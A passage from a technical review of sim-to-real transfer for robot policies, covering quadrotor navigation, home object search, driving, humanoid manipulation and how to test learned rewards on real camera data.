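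Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, put one such wish, avoiding obstacles, into an explicit limit. Training minimizes the task cost J while keeping a safety cost C, which rises as the drone gets closer to an obstacle, below a threshold α. A penalty weight λ adjusts itself as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − α))

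Here η is a step size. While the drone flies too close to obstacles, λ grows and safety gets more weight. Once C falls below the threshold, λ shrinks. The table compares this method with fixed weights and an earlier penalty-based method, B2N, over 10,240 simulated flights. In 95 percent of flights, the drone stayed at least as far from every obstacle's surface as the distance in the last column. A negative distance means the drone was inside an obstacle.

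| Training | Reached the goal | Entered an obstacle | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, λ = 4 | 100% | 99.2% | −0.66 m |
| Fixed weight, λ = 16 | 67.9% | 8.7% | −0.04 m |
| Fixed weight, λ = 32 | 19.4% | 0.3% | +0.08 m |
| Self-adjusting weight | 100% | 0.4% | +0.02 m |
| B2N | 100% | 0% | +0.67 m |

The success rate in the first row is extremely misleading, because the policy reached every goal but went through an obstacle on almost every flight.

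Which of the last two rows is better depends on what people want. Tan and colleagues favor the self-adjusting weight because its task cost was 31 percent lower than B2N's. It also reached 99.0 percent of goals with eight obstacles, compared with 58.3 percent for B2N. But B2N kept far more distance in the ordinary scenes, and a person standing in the obstacle's place might well prefer that. The experiment had no demonstrators, so it can't show how much distance is enough.

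Tan and colleagues then flew their policy on a real quadrotor, without further training, among four cylinders whose narrowest gap was 1.01 meters. It reached all 12 goals. The drone stayed clear of the obstacles on 11 of the 12 legs and went 8 centimeters into one on the other. It did not crash because the policy was avoiding virtual cylinders, which the physical obstacles only approximated. The researchers measure clearance from the drone's center of mass, so the rotors would have hit a solid cylinder long before the center got that far. They suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input to leave a margin.

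A motion-capture system helped supply the drone's position, and the policy received the location and size of every obstacle. So the flight is good evidence that the dynamics transferred, but it doesn't test whether the drone could find the obstacles with a camera. Eschmann and Loianno's real flight tests vision more directly, on an easier task. After four hours of training on synthetic images, a network on a small quadrotor turned the drone to match a target picture, while motion capture and a separate learned controller handled the rest of the flying.

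### A person's judgment and a person's formula

People can also teach a policy by judging its behavior. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) showed one person pairs of short clips of a simulated drone attempting power loops. The person chose the better clip from each pair, and software fitted a reward to 1,000 of these choices. Labeling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

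The same person had already written a reward for the maneuver by hand. It gave points for moving around the circle and deducted them for leaving the circle's plane or for jerky commands. Excluding ties, this reward matched the person's own choices in 561 of 924 comparisons, or 60.7 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. The comparison somewhat understates the reward's accuracy, because the clips lasted only 1.25 seconds and the software deliberately picked many pairs on which its reward models disagreed, which were probably close calls. Even so, a person who knew exactly what the maneuver should look like had trouble writing it down, which is a good reason to doubt that a written task score captures what pilots care about.

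The policy trained on the person's choices flew the loop on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. Another policy, trained with no handwritten reward, flew a vertical figure eight. Merk and colleagues don't report human ratings of the real flights, so it is unknown whether those flights kept the smoothness and timing that the person preferred in simulation.

### Skill in the air, and the missing test of intent

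The flights are strong evidence that flying skill can transfer from a simulator to a real quadrotor. Part of the reason is that quadrotors are unusually well suited to it. Tan and colleagues point out that a quadrotor's normal flight dynamics are smooth and involve no contact, whereas a robot arm or a walking robot touches things constantly. On many of the drones, conventional onboard controllers also handled the fastest corrections.

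There is very little evidence on whether the demonstrators' intent carried over to real drones. In most of the successful flights, engineers supplied the aim as a path, a series of gates or a set of coordinates. Some policies did learn from human demonstrations in a simulator. Of these, the landing policies were never tested outside the simulator, and the instruction-following drones were evaluated with task scores and example flights, but not with measurements of the pilots' unstated habits.

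A landing experiment could fill this gap at modest cost. The developer would measure touchdown speed in 100 simulated landings by people who hadn't been told how fast to land, and set a limit that 95 of those landings met. The same people would then land a real drone a few times, to check that the simulator hadn't made them careless. The trained policy would land the real drone too, and the developer would count hard landings on the pad separately from misses. If the policy hit the pad as often as before but landed hard more often, it would have kept the skill the old test measured but lost the gentle touchdown its demonstrators wanted. The developer would still have to find out whether the policy's goal had changed or the real drone's motor was weaker than the simulated one.

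## What happened when such policies ran on ground robots

Researchers have run at least half of the test missing for drones on ground robots. People demonstrated a task in a simulator, software learned to imitate their actions, and the resulting policy ran on a real robot in places not used in training. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment in six homes in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*. They measured whether the robot arrived, but not whether it moved around a home as people would want.

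### Searching six real homes

The robot starts in an unfamiliar home and has to find one of six kinds of object, such as a couch or a toilet. At each step it rolls forward 25 centimeters, turns 30 degrees or stops. A run succeeds if the robot stops within a meter of the right kind of object after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions.

The cloned policy came from *Habitat-Web* (2022), a project in which people recorded 80,000 such searches in the Habitat simulator. The project aimed to teach the policy how people search as well as how to reach the target, and in simulation the policy did learn to search efficiently. It turns camera and depth images directly into actions.

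Gervet and colleagues also ran two other systems. The modular system builds a floor map with the objects marked on it, then uses a learned component to choose where to look next and a conventional planner to drive. The learned component was trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations. The classical system builds the same map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area, regardless of what it is looking for.

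| System | Reported success in simulation | Success in real homes (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned from human demonstrations | 77% | 14 (23%) |
| Modular | 81% | 54 (90%) |
| Classical | 78% | 48 (80%) |

The published log of runs allows a rough sorting of the cloned policy's 46 failures. In 18, the robot exceeded the collision limit, and in 8 more it ran out of steps. The other 20 ended within both limits, so the robot presumably stopped in the wrong place. The log doesn't show whether it saw the couch and stopped two meters short, which is a skill failure, or stopped beside the wrong piece of furniture. Gervet and colleagues describe robots that detected the right object but didn't stop near it, and robots that kept returning to rooms they had already searched. Both problems look more like lost skill than a changed aim.

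A run could count as successful with as many as 20 collisions, so the test barely measured whether the robot avoided hitting furniture, which most people would want from a robot in their living room. Only 6 of the modular system's 54 successful runs were free of collisions, and none of the cloned policy's 14 were. The modular system averaged 3.6 collisions per successful run, and the cloned policy averaged 6.9. The robot detected collisions with a laser scanner, so some may have been near misses.

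The simulator's scoring gave the modular system 733 successes in 1,093 episodes, or 67 percent. Gervet and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found 157 in which the robot had done what people wanted. It had reached an object of the right kind, but these episodes were wrongly scored as failures because the object lacked a label. Counting them as successes raised the rate to 81 percent.

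### The policy that scored 77 percent

The figures in the cloned policy's fall from 77 to 23 percent come from two different policies. Gervet and colleagues trained four variants, tested each ten times in one real home, then chose the best for all six homes. They also scanned that home to make a simulated replica. The variants differed in three ways: whether the simulated camera matched the robot's, whether the network that labels objects in the image was trained on simulated or real images, and whether reinforcement learning followed the imitation learning.

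| Variant | Camera | Object labeling learned from | Training | Simulation benchmark | Simulated replica | Real home (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 77% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 71% | 70% | 0 |
| 3 | Robot's | Real images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 61% | 60% | 1 |
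| 4 | Robot's | Real images | Imitation only | 48% | 50% | 3 |

The 77 percent was variant 1's score in simulation, and that variant never succeeded in the real home. Variant 4, which ran in all six homes, dropped from 48 percent in simulation to 23 percent, less than half the headline drop. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the simulation benchmark allowed 500 steps and the real runs only 200.

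The table seems to show that the better a variant did in simulation, the worse it did in reality. The simulated half of that claim is solid, since it rests on more than a thousand episodes per variant, but ten real episodes can't separate 3 successes from 0. If two equally good policies had three successes between them, all three would go to the same policy about one time in five. (The correlations between simulated and real outcomes that the paper prints for variants 1 and 2 can't be right either, because a correlation is undefined when every real run fails.)

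The finding about object labeling is the best supported by other evidence, because Gervet and colleagues also tested the labeling networks separately. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and outlining objects. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. A network trained on real photographs dropped less, from 0.50 on real images to 0.35 on simulated ones.

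The camera mattered because the benchmark's covered 79 degrees horizontally and the robot's only 42, so a policy trained with the wider view saw far less of each room on the robot than it was used to. Matching the simulated camera to the robot's lowered performance in simulation by six percentage points, probably because the narrower view makes the task harder.

The finding on reinforcement learning is weaker. After imitation, variants 1 to 3 practiced for 150 million steps with a reward only for finding the object. Gervet and colleagues conclude that this practice can overfit to the simulator, but the real-world evidence is 1 success in 10 trials with it and 3 in 10 without it. The suspicion is still reasonable, because rewarding only success encourages a policy to exploit the simulator's images and gives it no incentive to keep searching the way the demonstrators did.

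Adding noise to the simulated depth images made the policy worse on the real robot. The noise model came with the simulator and probably didn't resemble the errors of the robot's depth camera. This fits the advice to measure first and randomize what is left, because the wrong noise gives the policy another inaccuracy to learn.

The modular system failed for almost entirely different reasons in simulation and in real homes. In simulation, 18.6 percent of episodes failed. Misrecognized objects accounted for 10.1 points of this, faults in the scanned floor plans for 5.5, and poor exploration for 3.0. In the real homes, depth camera errors caused five of the six failures. In some, noise closed off a doorway on the map, and in others a mirror or television screen caused false readings. Poor exploration caused the sixth. A developer who used the simulation results to decide what to fix would have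 started with object recognition, which would have prevented none of the failures in these homes.

### Maps instead of pixels

Gervet and colleagues recommend abstraction, which also worked for the acrobatic drones. In the modular system, the part that sets the robot's destination takes a floor map as input instead of camera images. Each 5-centimeter cell of the map has yes-or-no entries for obstacles, explored space and every kind of object. A simulated couch and a real one cover much the same cells, however different they look on camera. The developer can also replace the labeling network without retraining the rest.

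The map also limits which human habits a policy can learn. If demonstrators stayed well away from a sleeping dog but the map doesn't label dogs, the dog appears as an obstacle like a table leg, and the policy can't learn to treat it differently. The developer should therefore check that the abstract input contains the information each written constraint depends on.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of abstraction, because the modular system also had a planner and didn't learn from people. Gervet and colleagues note that they didn't try a cloned policy with abstract inputs. An earlier driving experiment compared cloned policies with and without abstract inputs, though a program supplied the demonstrations.

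### Who taught the cars

Transfer in driving goes back to ALVINN. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) describes how it learned to follow lanes from synthetic road images and then steered a physical vehicle. Software that draws a road also records where the road goes, so such images can be labeled without a human driver. ALVINN's transfer is therefore not necessarily evidence about human intent.

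Müller and colleagues trained a policy for a one-fifth-scale truck in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. A program with an exact map provided the demonstrations, driving for 28 hours on streets without other traffic or pedestrians. The policy received an image in which every pixel was marked "road" or "not road." It output the directions to two points, 5 and 20 meters ahead, and a conventional controller steered toward them.

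On real streets, this policy reached the end of the road in all 11 trials. Policies trained on color images from the same demonstrator did so in at most 3 of 11, even when the simulated weather was varied. Both kinds of policy learned by imitation, so this is better evidence for abstraction than the comparison in the six homes, but 11 short trials are not many.

The truck then drove three longer routes, 2.8 kilometers in all. Müller and colleagues counted missed turns separately from infractions such as scraping the curb. The truck missed 4 of 23 turns on the first attempt, had ten mild infractions and once got stuck on a curb. This scoring comes close to separating pursuit of the wrong goal from lack of skill, because a truck that drives smoothly past the turn it was told to take is driving competently in the wrong direction, whatever the cause. However, the truck's input does not show traffic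 lights, and a pedestrian appears only as a gap in the road, so the policy could not have learned courtesy from any demonstrator.

People did demonstrate for Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. They recorded two hours of driving in CARLA and another two with a real small truck. The truck's policy learned from the real recordings, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from simulation. It is useful here because it treats the driver's intention as a variable:

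a = E(o, h)

A driver's actions depend on what the driver observes and what the driver intends, such as reaching a particular destination. A policy that receives only the observations can't tell which way to go at a fork. ALVINN's creator reported that ALVINN often swung back and forth at forks. Codevilla and colleagues had drivers press a button for "left," "right" or "straight" as they approached an intersection, and trained the policy on both the command and the image. On a real route with 14 intersections, their robotic truck missed no turns and needed a person to intervene an average of 0.67 times per run.

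In the paper's simulated training town, a policy without commands drove competently but often to the wrong place. It covered 5.76 kilometers between infractions, compared with 2.34 for the policy that followed commands, because it was free to take the easier option at every intersection. But it reached its destination in only 20 percent of episodes, compared with 88 percent for the other policy.

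The people who made the recordings in the simulator stayed below 60 kilometers per hour and tried not to hit anything, but they ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A policy that copied their driving perfectly would run red lights because of the demonstrations, not because of a transfer error or a lack of skill. The researchers never put the policy trained on these recordings in a real vehicle.

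Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, moved a driving policy from a simulator to a full-size car. Their demonstrator was an autopilot that knew its exact distance from the center of the lane. They trained one network to translate between simulated and real road images through a shared encoding, and another to steer from that encoding. The real images needed no steering labels. On a private country road with no traffic, the car drove 3 kilometers at 10 kilometers per hour without an intervention. A policy transferred directly from the simulator needed an intervention every 9 meters.

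The successful policy matched recorded real steering less closely than a rule that always drives straight ahead. On a scale where full lock is 1, the policy's average error was 0.081 and the rule's was 0.019. The rule's error was low because the recorded road was mostly straight, yet it drove only 23 meters between interventions. Closeness to recorded actions is a poor measure of whether a policy can drive or does what the drivers meant.

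Bewley and colleagues found that the policy drove properly on city streets only when the image translation was correct. When the translation turned a car into a footpath, the safety driver had to take over. To an observer, the vehicle would appear to be steering toward an obstacle, although the steering may have suited the translated image.

### Following a recorded human motion

A humanoid robot can imitate people more literally, by following a recording of a person's whole-body movement. The recording becomes a reference motion, which gives the trunk's position and orientation and every joint angle at each moment. A controller trained in simulation, such as SONIC or BeyondMimic, follows the reference as closely as balance allows. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) lists such motion imitation among the areas with strong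 transfer results.

A reference motion specifies in detail how a robot should move. Following it closely is nearly all a dance requires, but a robot can follow it closely and still fail to pick something up.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, ran into this problem while making training data. People steered a simulated humanoid through a task 15 times, and software adapted those motions to new layouts for SONIC to follow. The simulated robot often finished its walk slightly out of place, so its hand closed beside the object. The researchers corrected for this by moving the simulated furniture to match where the robot had stopped, then running the motion again. On one task, 61 percent of attempts succeeded with all corrections in place, but only 16 percent did without this one. Real furniture can't be moved to fit the robot's position, so a policy on hardware has to use vision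 to choose its own motions.

### Humanoids and hands in 2026

The policies trained on this data generated their own motions from images taken by a camera in the robot's head. The robot, a Unitree G1, had three tasks: put a banana in a basket, squat to pick up a hat and place it on a cabinet, and close a cabinet door with its foot and then carry a basket to a stool. The table gives the number of complete successes in 20 real trials per task.

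| Training data per task | Banana | Hat | Basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 8 | 11 | 9 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated demonstrations | 7 | 10 | 9 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated demonstrations | 12 | 15 | 13 | 66.7% |

Policies trained on simulated demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on the same number of real ones, but simulation can produce more demonstrations with little extra effort. Yang, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra generate 100 demonstrations for the banana and hat tasks, starting from the same human recordings. Policies trained on those succeeded in 4 of 20 banana trials and none of the 20 hat trials.

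The researchers scored each stage as well as the whole task. With 800 simulated demonstrations, the robot reached the table in all 20 banana trials, picked up the banana in 15 and placed it in 12. These scores show at which stage a run failed but not how, since missing the banana and grasping another object would both count as a failed pick.

They also moved the robot's starting point, the objects and the targets. Across 100 such trials, policies trained on simulated data succeeded 69 percent of the time, and those trained on real data 23 percent. The difference reflects coverage, because the simulated demonstrations included the changed layouts and the real ones didn't. In one setting, the robot had to put a different object in a different place. The policy trained on real data succeeded in one of five trials, while the policy trained on simulated data succeeded every time. It would be useful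 to know whether the robot reached for the old object in the four failures, since that would be a clear wrong-aim failure.

In a small experiment on the banana task, a policy trained on 25 real and 25 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. The researchers then replayed the simulated motions on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with those from its camera. With the same actions and real images, the policy succeeded in all 10 trials. The simulated actions were evidently good enough, and the simulated images had limited the policy's success. More realistic rendering also helped. With 100 simulated demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 7 of 20 trials using photo-based images of the scene and in 3 of 20 using ordinary computer graphics.

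In *Demo2Skill* (Xiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a phone recorded one person doing each task by hand in the real world. An AI agent rebuilt the scene in a simulator, adapted the motion to a robot hand and produced 500 variations. In real trials, policies trained only on these variations succeeded in 8 of 11 attempts at picking and placing, 5 of 11 at two-handed tasks, and 6 of 11 at turning an object within the robot's hand.

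The method preserves the order of the steps in a demonstration, the contacts between hand and object, and the final state of the object. The wrist may take any collision-free route to the object. This is sensible when the person's route was arbitrary, but, as with MimicGen, the method can lose a detour that the person took out of care.

In another test, with thin-rimmed bowls, Xiao and colleagues scored the grasp and the whole task separately. An AI agent controlled the robot, first with a general grasping skill and then with one derived from a human video. Successful grasps rose from 3 to 9 of 11, and completed tasks from 1 to 8. Better grasping therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, which is good evidence that the robot gained skill from the video. The robot had little opportunity to reveal a wrong goal in this test.

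A newer kind of policy, the world-action model, predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. On a real arm, it succeeded in 5 of 10 trials at lifting a banana, 5 of 10 at lifting a brick, 2 of 10 at opening a drawer, and 2 of 10 at putting a strawberry in a bowl, an average of 35 percent. The result is evidence only about skill, because all the demonstrations came from a motion planner rather than from people.

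Wang and colleagues also compared the predicted images with those from the live camera. The two looked alike during the approach, grasp and lift, but the researchers didn't measure how closely they matched. An assessor could eventually use such predictions to catch a mistake before the robot makes it, for example when the predicted image shows the hand around the wrong object. The arm also lifted a bottle that was in none of the demonstrations. The researchers take this as a sign of general skill. They may be right, but a policy that lifts whatever is in front of it would also have lifted the bottle.

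Xue and colleagues got a humanoid to open doors without any human demonstrations of the task. They first used reinforcement learning to train a policy that was given the door's exact position. A second policy, using only a color camera and the robot's own joint and motion readings, learned to copy the first and then practiced in simulation, where it was rewarded mainly for success. In simulated tests on unseen doors, it succeeded 5 to 20 percent of the time when the training images never varied, and 81 to 86 percent when they included a wide range of textures and lighting.

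The camera policy then opened real doors in 83 percent of trials, so the 2022 findings are not a general rule. A policy that works from raw images can transfer to a real robot, even after reinforcement learning, if its training images vary enough.

Expert operators steering the same robot through a headset succeeded in 80 percent of trials, and beginners in 60 percent. The policy was also 23 to 32 percent faster than the operators. Xue and colleagues attribute the operators' slowness to the awkward controls, which don't let them feel the door's resistance. That is probably right for these trials, but someone who opens a door slowly in case a colleague is behind it would also score worse on speed.

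## Testing a learned reward on real sensor data

Gervet and colleagues trained an object-labeling network on simulated images, and it did much worse on real ones. A learned reward that scores camera images is a similar kind of network, so it can fail in the same way. The failure is harder to spot because a wrong score looks like a right one. A developer who wants to use the reward on hardware for planning, further training or grading real runs should first test it on real recordings.

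### The same behavior in different images

Let s be what happens in a run, and let c be the sensor conditions, such as lighting, noise and the camera's position. The camera turns both into images o(s, c), and the reward R scores the images:

score = R(o(s, c))

The learned reward R was trained on images produced under the simulator's conditions. The conditions c are different on the real robot, so R receives images unlike any in its training data, and that data didn't determine what R should output for them. R is still the same function, and the robot may behave as it did in simulation. The problem therefore differs from reward ambiguity under new dynamics, where the robot's actions have new outcomes.

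Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* that rewards computed from raw images can reflect camera shifts, lighting or background clutter instead of the task. An older method, VIPER, trains a model to predict the next frame of expert videos, then scores a run by the probability the model assigns to the run's frames. Dim light could make every frame improbable and so lower the score of even a perfect run.

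A new viewpoint can also hide whether a task succeeded. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a cube standing behind another can look much like a cube stacked on top of it. A reward that receives only that view may score a failed stack as a success.

New objects can also make a learned reward fail. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards in a simulated scene absent from training. A proxy reward, a small network fitted to a handwritten reward, gave meaningless scores there. The handwritten reward still worked because it used the simulator's exact object positions. This evidence is thin because it consists of reward curves for one successful run. Policies trained on the proxy reward also did worse than policies trained on the handwritten one, but the researchers didn't test any of this on a real robot.

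### A shift in score or a change of ranking

Suppose a reward scores three runs of the delivery robot, first through the simulated camera and then through two different real ones.

| Run | Simulated camera | Real camera 1 | Real camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the door and keeps its distance | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the door but brushes past someone | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hits a lamppost | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

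Camera 1 lowers every score by 0.3. The ranking stays the same, so training that compares runs still favors the polite run. The shift matters only if an assessor uses a fixed threshold. For example, if runs must score above 0.65 to pass, all three would now fail.

With camera 2, glare lowers the polite run's score by 0.4 and the others by 0.1. The average drop is 0.2, smaller than with camera 1, but brushing past someone now ranks first, so further training would favor it. This is reward drift, which the average change in score doesn't show.

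Even a uniform shift can change the ranking if it applies at every step. Suppose the three runs take 100, 60 and 20 steps, training adds up the step scores, and a new camera lowers each step's score by 0.01. The totals become −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the run that hits the lamppost early now ranks highest. An offline test should therefore combine step scores the same way training or planning will.

### Measuring the ranking

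The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (correct pairs + ½ · tied pairs) / (successes · failures)

An AUROC of 1 means every success scores higher than every failure, random scores give about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means failures tend to score higher. Adding the same number to every run's score leaves AUROC unchanged, so the developer should report the typical shift in score separately.

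In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a wheeled humanoid. People teleoperated the robot to pick up a cube, lift a pot and open scissors, and recorded 25 successes and 25 failures for each task, which gives 625 success-failure pairs per task. A language model had written the rewards as code, guided by a graph of which physical quantities affect success in simulated tasks. The rewards' AUROCs were 0.996, 0.953 and 0.945, an average of about 0.965. Without the graph, the same language model wrote rewards that averaged 0.539, barely better than chance.

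The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how well these rewards would work with a new camera or in poor light, because they score recorded positions and movements instead of images. The researchers also scored only recordings and didn't train a policy on the real robot.

An average this high can also hide a serious flaw. Suppose a test set has 25 successes and 25 failures, where 24 of the failures are fumbles and the other is a smooth lift of the wrong pot. If the reward ranks every fumble below every success but ranks the wrong pot above every success, it gets 600 of 625 pairs right, an AUROC of 0.96. Separate AUROCs would be 1 for skill failures and 0 for wrong-aim failures.

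The number of pairs also overstates the sample size, because the 625 pairs come from only 50 recordings. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 from 25 successes and 25 failures has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.14. With only five failures, the margin is about 0.2.

### Running the test

1. Teleoperate the real robot through successes, skill failures and wrong-aim failures, using the sensors it will have in service. Stage a violation of every written constraint, with a mannequin in place of a pedestrian where necessary.
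2. If the reward takes a written instruction, create more wrong-aim failures by changing the instruction. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, did this with successful recordings. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to put it on a shelf. This is cheap, but it can't produce failures of manner, such as passing too close to someone.
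3. Record under several sensor conditions, changing one thing at a time. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) describes a simple physical setup for testing policies, with an extra bulb that casts shadows, dimmed lights, and a red book and a toy tower as distractors. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated benchmark for policies, turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees and moves it up to twice as far away. Two cameras running at once can record the same run from two viewpoints.
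4. Choose the lowest acceptable AUROC for each failure type, then score the recordings with the reward frozen.
5. Report AUROC for each failure type under each condition, along with the number of recordings. Compare successes only with failures from the same condition. If people recorded all the successes in the morning and all the failures at dusk, a reward that measured only brightness would get a perfect 1.
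6. Repeat the test after any change to the lens, camera mount, exposure settings or image-processing software. Repeat it on a schedule too, because, as *RoboChallenge* (2025) notes, lighting can differ from day to day and camera positions drift over time.

### When only the camera changes

Few tests appear to hold the robot's behavior fixed and change only the sensor conditions. Tu and colleagues ran one of the most direct, using Robometer, a pretrained model that estimates task completion from video on a scale from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned it separately for four simulated tasks, then scored test runs from 17 camera positions.

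The table shows results for the version that uses ordinary images from one camera. Error is the average distance from the true progress. Ordering is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of moments from the same run that are in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Task | Error, familiar angles | Error, far angles | Ordering, familiar angles | Ordering, far angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
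| Push a cube | 0.074 | 0.163 | 0.815 | 0.715 |
| Insert a peg | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.782 | 0.693 |
| Pick up a cube | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.823 | 0.801 |
| Stack cubes | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.711 | 0.707 |

The new angles roughly doubled the error on two tasks and had little effect on the other two, so a reward that passes on one task still needs testing on the next. The ordering of the scores also got worse on the two tasks where the error doubled. A uniform shift can't change the ordering, so the new angles must have shifted some scores more than others. These figures compare moments within a run, so they don't show whether a bad run ever outscored a good one.

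Li and colleagues report that their learned reward stays stable when irrelevant parts of the image change. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the reward ranks runs correctly.

The researchers' policy training shows that a poor reward can greatly reduce success even without a new camera. On 12 simulated tasks, policies trained on the benchmark's own reward succeeded 56.8 percent of the time. Adding the researchers' learned reward raised this to 94.3 percent, but adding VIPER lowered it to 39.9 percent and adding another video-based reward lowered it to 13.1 percent. Both rewards that lowered success had learned from expert videos of the benchmark's own tasks.

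### Rewards that went on to train real robots

Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of 14 types of real robots. Each model rated runs from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its ratings with reference ratings that people had checked. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.665 points.

Accuracy varied widely between sets of recordings. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set and 1.366 on another. The sets differ in robot, task, scene and viewpoint, so the effect of the camera can't be isolated from these figures. Average error also counts uniform shifts in the ratings as well as ranking mistakes. If the correct ratings are 2, 3 and 5 and a model gives 1, 2 and 4, its average error is one level even though its ranking is perfect.

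Lee and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with different sources of reward to train policies on a real arm, and ran each policy for 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgment | – | 75% | 90% |

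The reward model that did better on recordings also trained better policies. In a separate simulated experiment, reward accuracy and policy success correlated at 0.83. Offline tests therefore help predict whether a policy trained with a given reward will learn a skill.

In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a pretrained video model to score failed runs by their similarity to successful ones. Their benchmark of 700 successes and 300 failures includes camera and lighting changes, sensor noise and cluttered backgrounds, which is nearly what a test for reward drift needs. However, they report only pooled results, so the reward could fail under one condition without the total showing it.

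The most striking figure is a correlation of 0.998 between the reward and elapsed time in successful runs, but the method makes a high value almost inevitable. It compares a growing part of each video with the full video, and the two become more alike as the part grows. The policy results are better evidence. On five real tasks, including folding a towel and picking out a named playing card, offline training with the reward raised two models' success by an average of 66.8 and 86.7 percent over ordinary imitation.

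Even a rough learned reward can improve a policy. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about half of its estimates were within 0.2 of the correct label, yet using them to weight demonstrations improved policies on all four real tasks tested.

These rewards all measure success or progress toward it, so the policy results don't show whether a reward fitted to unstated constraints would still work with a different camera. A developer with such a reward will have to test it by staging violations of those constraints.

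### Contradictory scores for the same run

The wording of an instruction is another input that can change while the behavior stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions for 2,390 recordings of real robots. They counted how often a model gave the same run a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

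When the new wordings described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory answers on 60.7 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.4 percent, and the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model on only 8.6 percent. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong by about one level on average.

Jeung and colleagues only scored recordings, but they also tested whether the models could pick the better of two runs of the same task. The models did so between 61.4 and 85.5 percent of the time. Models that contradicted themselves more often generally ranked runs less accurately, with a correlation of −0.89.

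### Repairing a reward that fails

One repair is to penalize inconsistency during training. Jeung and colleagues added the variance of a run's scores across paraphrases to the training loss:

L = L_pred + λ · Var(scores for the same run)

Here L_pred is the ordinary prediction error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Contradictions in a small model fell from 20.0 to 5.7 percent. Much of that improvement may come from training on labeled runs rather than from the penalty, because RoboReward's model of the same size reached 8.6 percent without it. The same loss could be applied to recordings of one run from several cameras, but nobody in these studies tried it.

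Another repair is to add a camera. Tu and colleagues gave the model a second, fixed view and the exact position and direction of both cameras. On the cube-pushing task, this reduced the error at far angles from 0.163 to 0.043. Averaging separate scores from the two views reduced it only to 0.111.

A developer can also translate real images into simulated ones before scoring them. XIPER, a method that Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, does this with a translator T:

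r_t = log p(T(o_t) | T(o_{t−k}), …, T(o_{t−1}))

The model p learns from simulated expert videos to predict the next frame from the previous k frames, and the reward is higher when the robot's translated frame matches p's prediction. The translator learns from random movements, both simulated and real, so training it requires no expert recordings from the real robot.

On a real arm reaching for a target, the translator removed cables and other visual clutter, and the scores rose and fell with the true reward. The only evidence is example curves from random movements, without an AUROC, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the real arm. The expert videos came from trained policies, not people. In separate experiments that trained policies in simulation, a slightly worse translator made a pole-balancing policy fail completely.

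Translation can remove details that matter to human intent. Removing cables is helpful, but a translator trained on empty simulated sidewalks might also remove a pedestrian, much as the one Bewley and colleagues used turned a car into a footpath. The staged violations therefore have to go through the translator as well.

It may be simplest to score clearance using a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest person, rather than images. The scoring then takes only a few lines of code, and a change in lighting or camera angle won't affect the result.

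## Telling lost skill from a changed aim

A policy can learn a wrong aim from its demonstrations or from practice in the simulator, even if the reward is correct. On the real robot, a wrong aim may look like poor skill or like good performance. To tell a wrong aim from either, a developer needs tests in which the intended aim and the likely wrong one require different actions.

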